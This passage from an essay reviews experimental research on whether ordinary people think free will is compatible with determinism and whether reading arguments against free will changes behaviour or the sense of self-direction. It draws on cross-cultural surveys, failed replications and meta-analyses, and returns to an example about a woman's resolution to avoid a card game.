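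Sixty people is a small sample for choosing between causal graphs, and errors in measuring either set of beliefs could lead the method to the wrong graph. An intervention would be better evidence. Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, tried one by adding a statement to the stories that determinism does not make people's thoughts ineffective. Participants then agreed less with the bypassing statements and attributed more freedom and responsibility to the people in the stories. Rose and Nichols reply that the addition reduced bypassing judgments about Universe A only from 66% to 49%, so about half the participants still made them after reading that they were false.

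In another experiment, Rose and Nichols compared decisions with other events in a determined universe. They recruited 158 people and kept the 95 who passed two simple comprehension checks. Some read about John's decision about French fries, some about John adding 39 and 6 in his head, and some about an earthquake that knocks over a tree. Each group rated, from 1 to 7, a statement that the earlier step has no effect on the later one. Participants also said whether events of that kind happen in such a universe.

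| Event | Average agreement that the earlier step has no effect | Said there are no such events |
|---|---|---|
| People make decisions | 4.75 | 47% |
| People add numbers | 3.50 | 12% |
| Trees fall over | 2.00 | 0% |

Nearly half of those who read the story about John's lunch denied that people in his universe make decisions, although it had just described him making one. Rose and Nichols suggest that many people think a decision must be undetermined to count as a decision. These people may agree that decisions in John's universe have no effect because they think nobody there makes any.

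This plausibly explains the answers, but it doesn't make them true. If a decision has to be undetermined, and Mara's refusal was determined, then we need another word for what she did on Friday. Whatever we call it, she thought about the game, made a plan and carried it out, and the experiments on planning show that such plans can affect behaviour. Mara could lose confidence in her resolution by misunderstanding determinism or by having too grand an idea of what a decision is, so she has reason to worry about either mistake.

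### Whether participants understand determinism

In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, Knobe (2025) takes even people's oddest answers at face value. He reports that people think someone in a determined universe could crave ice cream and give in to the craving, but could not resist it. They also think a computer's output in that universe would still depend on its data and code, while a person's actions would not depend on the person's beliefs and values. Knobe concludes that ordinary people hold a very extreme incompatibilist view, and that researchers shouldn't keep rewriting their stories until this view disappears.

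If Knobe is right about what people think, their view conflicts with much of the evidence about self-control. Neither resisting a craving nor giving in to it requires an uncaused event, so people in a determined universe could resist cravings for the same reasons people do here, such as a promise or an if-then plan.

Samuel Murray, replying to Knobe, doubts that people have any settled view of determinism. In research with Thomas Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis, he found that a fair number of participants agreed to three statements about the same person: that it makes no sense to say he made his own choice, that he will act this way no matter what, and that there was a slight chance he could have chosen otherwise even if everything before the choice had been the same. Murray thinks such people lack the concept of determinism. Knobe thinks they have conflicting intuitions, as many philosophers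 do. Both acknowledge that it is hard to tell from a questionnaire which explanation is right.

People who say that determined agents are free can also misunderstand the story. In one study that Inarimori and colleagues describe, a supercomputer that is always right predicts that Jeremy will rob a bank. Participants rated the chance that he would do something else, and any answer above zero contradicts the story. Of those who read a concrete version, 79% said he had free will, but only 27% both said this and rated the chance as zero. Nadelhoffer and colleagues call this error intrusion, because people bring their belief in an undetermined world into a story that rules it out. In a study that used the story about John's French fries, 67% of participants agreed with at least one of four statements meant to detect this error.

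Some of these statements may be unfair to compatibilists. One says that John could have decided against the fries even though earlier events completely caused his decision. David Lewis could have agreed with that and still understood determinism, because he thought people can have abilities they are determined not to use. A much better test is the statement that John could have decided differently with the whole past held fixed.

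Some evidence about fatalism is clearer. *An error theory for compatibilist intuitions* (Feltz and Millan, 2015) reports five studies in which people distinguished fatalism from determinism. Many participants still held a man responsible for killing his wife when God's foreknowledge made the killing inevitable, which suggests that they would hold people responsible whatever happened in the story. But the story did not rule out that he killed her because he decided to, and later research found that many participants assumed this. When researchers said explicitly that his mental states played no causal role, most people no longer thought he was free or responsible. So people seem to care whether a person's thoughts affect what that person does, even when they are confused about determinism.

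### Two murders in twenty countries

Most of this research used American participants. Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, surveyed 5,268 people in twenty countries and sixteen languages. About half read a version of the story about Bill, who lives in a determined universe and blows up his family. The others read about Martin, whose case comes from an argument by Harry Frankfurt. Scientists have secretly put a chip in Martin's brain and will use it to make him kill his friend Adam if he decides not to. Martin decides to kill Adam on his own, so they never interfere.

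Neither man could have avoided killing, but only Bill's story traces his decision back to the beginning of the universe. The table gives the answers of those who passed a comprehension check, with averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Judgment | Bill | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Acted freely | 47% | 82% |
| Had control | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Deserved blame | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Deserved punishment | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Participants seem to have minded a lack of alternatives less than a history of causes reaching back before the agent. This resembles Paul Russell's idea of origination fate and suggests that the source claim matters to people who have never read philosophy. But the two cases also differ in other ways. Bill kills four people with a bomb, while Martin kills one man who is having an affair with his wife. Martin's story also gives no cause for his decision, so participants could have assumed that the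 decision began with him.

The contrast was also much weaker in Asia, where participants in mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia gave the two men similar amounts of blame and punishment. Hannikainen and colleagues link this to other research in which East Asians tended more than Westerners to explain people's behavior by their situation. Answers to the abstract question about Universe A seem to vary less between countries. In an earlier study, between 63% and 75% of participants in the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia said that nobody in Universe A could be fully responsible.

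Of those who read about Bill, 31% failed the comprehension check by denying that earlier events had brought about the murder. Hannikainen and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis. This makes the results easier to interpret, but the remaining participants may be unusually willing to accept determinism, at least in a story.

### What a survey can settle

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, who know what determinism means, about 59% of respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19% favoured libertarianism and 11% thought that there is no free will. Most of the others gave answers that didn't fit these options. The usual view among philosophers is therefore nearly the opposite of the Utah students' answer to the abstract question. David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the survey.

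These philosophers have considered far more arguments than the students, so their opinion probably deserves more weight, but it doesn't prove compatibilism. Philosophers may disagree about how much control "free will" requires, and we can't learn from a vote which of them has the better argument. Expertise may not remove the influence of personality. Extraverts are somewhat more likely than introverts to think that free will can exist under determinism, and Hannikainen and colleagues cite research that found the same pattern among people with expert knowledge of the debate.

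Surveys of ordinary people have some bearing on the philosophical dispute. Incompatibilists often say that their view is common sense. If most people disagreed with it once they understood the question, incompatibilists would need another argument and some explanation of why common sense is wrong. Compatibilists would have the same burden if most people sided with incompatibilists. Surveys currently give neither side much support, because too many participants misunderstand what they are judging.

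Even a clear result about what people believe would not show whether the causal claim is true. Mara's resolution could still be the reason she refused even if everybody believed it had no effect. Nichols and Knobe compare judgments of responsibility with judgments of probability, where people may apply their own standards correctly and still be wrong because the standards are faulty.

Surveys are more useful for finding out what the sense of self-direction consists of. ISSEP's *Belief in Free Will*, an essay for existential psychologists, summarises research that asked people to describe moments when they had felt free. They emphasised deliberating, acting with conscious intent, achieving goals and behaving morally. Mara's Friday would fit this description even if her resolution had causes going back a thousand years. However, people asked about their freest moments will naturally mention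 what made those moments special. If they assume that all their choices are uncaused, they have no reason to say so.

### Reading that free will is an illusion

In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published two experiments that seemed to show that people cheat more after reading arguments against free will. In the first, 30 students read passages from a book by the biologist Francis Crick, half of them an argument against free will and the rest a passage that didn't mention it. The students then did mental arithmetic on a computer. The experimenters told them that a fault would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar. Students who had read the argument against free will let more answers appear. In the second experiment, participants marked their own tests and paid themselves for each correct answer. Those who had read statements against free will paid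 themselves more.

Vohs and Schooler worried that messages that weaken belief in free will might give people an excuse to behave as they liked. Other researchers soon reported that weakening this belief made people more aggressive, less helpful, more conformist and less grateful, though also less eager to punish. Several teams then failed to replicate important results. Andrew Monroe and colleagues found no effect on moral behaviour, blame or punishment. In a later replication of the arithmetic experiment with 621 participants, researchers also tried an easier text and a better questionnaire, but these changes made no difference.

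*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The effects below are on nearly the same scale as *d*. A positive number means that people who encountered arguments against free will scored higher than the comparison group. The last column gives results from two methods that correct for small studies' tendency to report large effects.

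| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.33 or −0.31 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 | 0.06 or 0.13 |
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Punishing others | 9 | −0.15 | 0 |

The arguments slightly change what people say they believe. An effect of 0.29 means that a randomly picked person who had been given the arguments would report less belief in free will than a randomly picked person from the comparison group about 58% of the time. Part of this difference comes from experiments where the comparison group read arguments *for* free will. When that group read something neutral, the effect was 0.18. The effect was also smaller when people did another task before the questionnaire (0.21) than when they answered it straight away (0.38), so the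 change may fade within a session.

The evidence about conduct is much weaker. Before correction, antisocial behaviour seems to increase, but mostly in the smaller experiments. The unpublished experiments alone show no reliable effect. For cheating, conformity and punishment, even the uncorrected averages could easily be due to chance, and there are too few experiments to trust the corrections.

Genschow and colleagues also analyzed the significant results for all types of outcome together. If at least some of the effects were real, very low p-values should be more common than p-values just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. They found slight evidence of this pattern, but in the main analysis it disappeared when they removed the strongest result. They also found no clear evidence that the effects were absent.

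These experiments were too small to have much chance of detecting a realistic effect. In the experiments on intentions, behaviour changed at most about two thirds as much as the intention did. If behaviour followed belief in free will that closely, which would be surprising, a shift of 0.29 in belief would change behaviour by about 0.19. An experiment would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. Vohs and Schooler's first experiment had 30 people in total. Their result is therefore a poor reason to hide arguments against free will from the public. But the failed replications don't show what would happen to someone who became firmly convinced by those arguments and stayed convinced for years.

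### What happens to the sense of self-direction

Cheating is only indirectly related to whether people feel that they direct themselves. In 2016, Elizabeth Seto and Joshua Hicks studied something closer to that feeling. They reported that people who read arguments against free will felt more alienated from themselves than people who read arguments for it. But this difference may have arisen because the arguments for free will made people feel less alienated, while the arguments against it had no effect.

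Margaret Lynn and colleagues measured people's sense of agency in *Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency* (2014). When people act voluntarily, the act and its result tend to seem closer together in time than they are, and psychologists often use this effect as an indirect measure of feeling in control. Arguments against free will reduced this effect but did not change what people said about their own agency. This is a single experiment, and the indirect measure may reflect other things, such as how closely people paid attention. Still, the experiment gives no sign that participants stopped regarding their actions as their own.

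People may also keep their belief in freedom by changing their minds about what freedom requires. *Forget the Folk* reports an experiment in which some participants read an argument for determinism and others read an argument against it. Those who read the argument for determinism were more likely to say that it was compatible with free will than that it wasn't, while the other group tended to say that it was incompatible. This suggests that people want to keep free will and adjust their theories to allow it, though the argument for determinism may also have explained determinism better.

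Reading that their choices have causes seems to have little effect on people's sense of self-direction, at least in the short run. In Galen Strawson's example too, the choice between buying a cake and giving the money to Oxfam seems open whatever the shopper believes about its causes. These studies can't show whether the sense of self-direction is accurate, because that depends partly on whether people feel that they are uncaused origins of their choices or only that they are acting on their plans.

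### Mill's two beliefs

Mill predicted that people lose heart if they think they have no power to change themselves, but not if they only think their wish to change came from outside. To test this, a researcher could tell one group that every plan has causes and another that plans make no difference, and see which group gives up sooner. The experiments on free will didn't separate these messages. On one common questionnaire, arguments against free will raised belief in fate by 0.13, about as much as they lowered belief in free will. Some participants may therefore have taken away the message Mill thought harmless, and others the one he thought discouraging.

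Research on self-efficacy is also relevant to the discouraging belief. Self-efficacy is Bandura's term for people's confidence that they can do a particular thing. Genschow and colleagues point out that this differs from believing in free will, which is a much broader belief about choice. Someone can doubt that anyone is the ultimate source of a choice and still be quite sure they can turn down a card game. *The Impact of Changing Attitudes, Norms, and Self-Efficacy on Health-Related Intentions and Behavior* (Sheeran, Maki and colleagues, 2016) combined experiments that had succeeded in raising self-efficacy. Health behaviour improved by 0.47 on average.

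This fits Mill's view that people do more when they think their efforts will work. But it doesn't directly test his prediction, because those experiments raised confidence and Mill was worried about losing it. The treatments may also have taught people useful skills. The experiments on free will changed beliefs very little, so the lack of a clear effect in them only weakly supports Mill's claim that the other belief is harmless.

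Mill treats the two beliefs as separate, and logically they are, but the surveys suggest that many people move from one to the other. Someone who hears that earlier events cause every choice may infer that choosing is pointless and become discouraged. Mara could avoid this if whoever tells her what caused her resolution also explains that the resolution can help cause what she does on Friday. They might have to explain it more than once, since about half of Murray and Nahmias's participants read a similar explanation about Universe A and still said that people's thoughts there had no effect.
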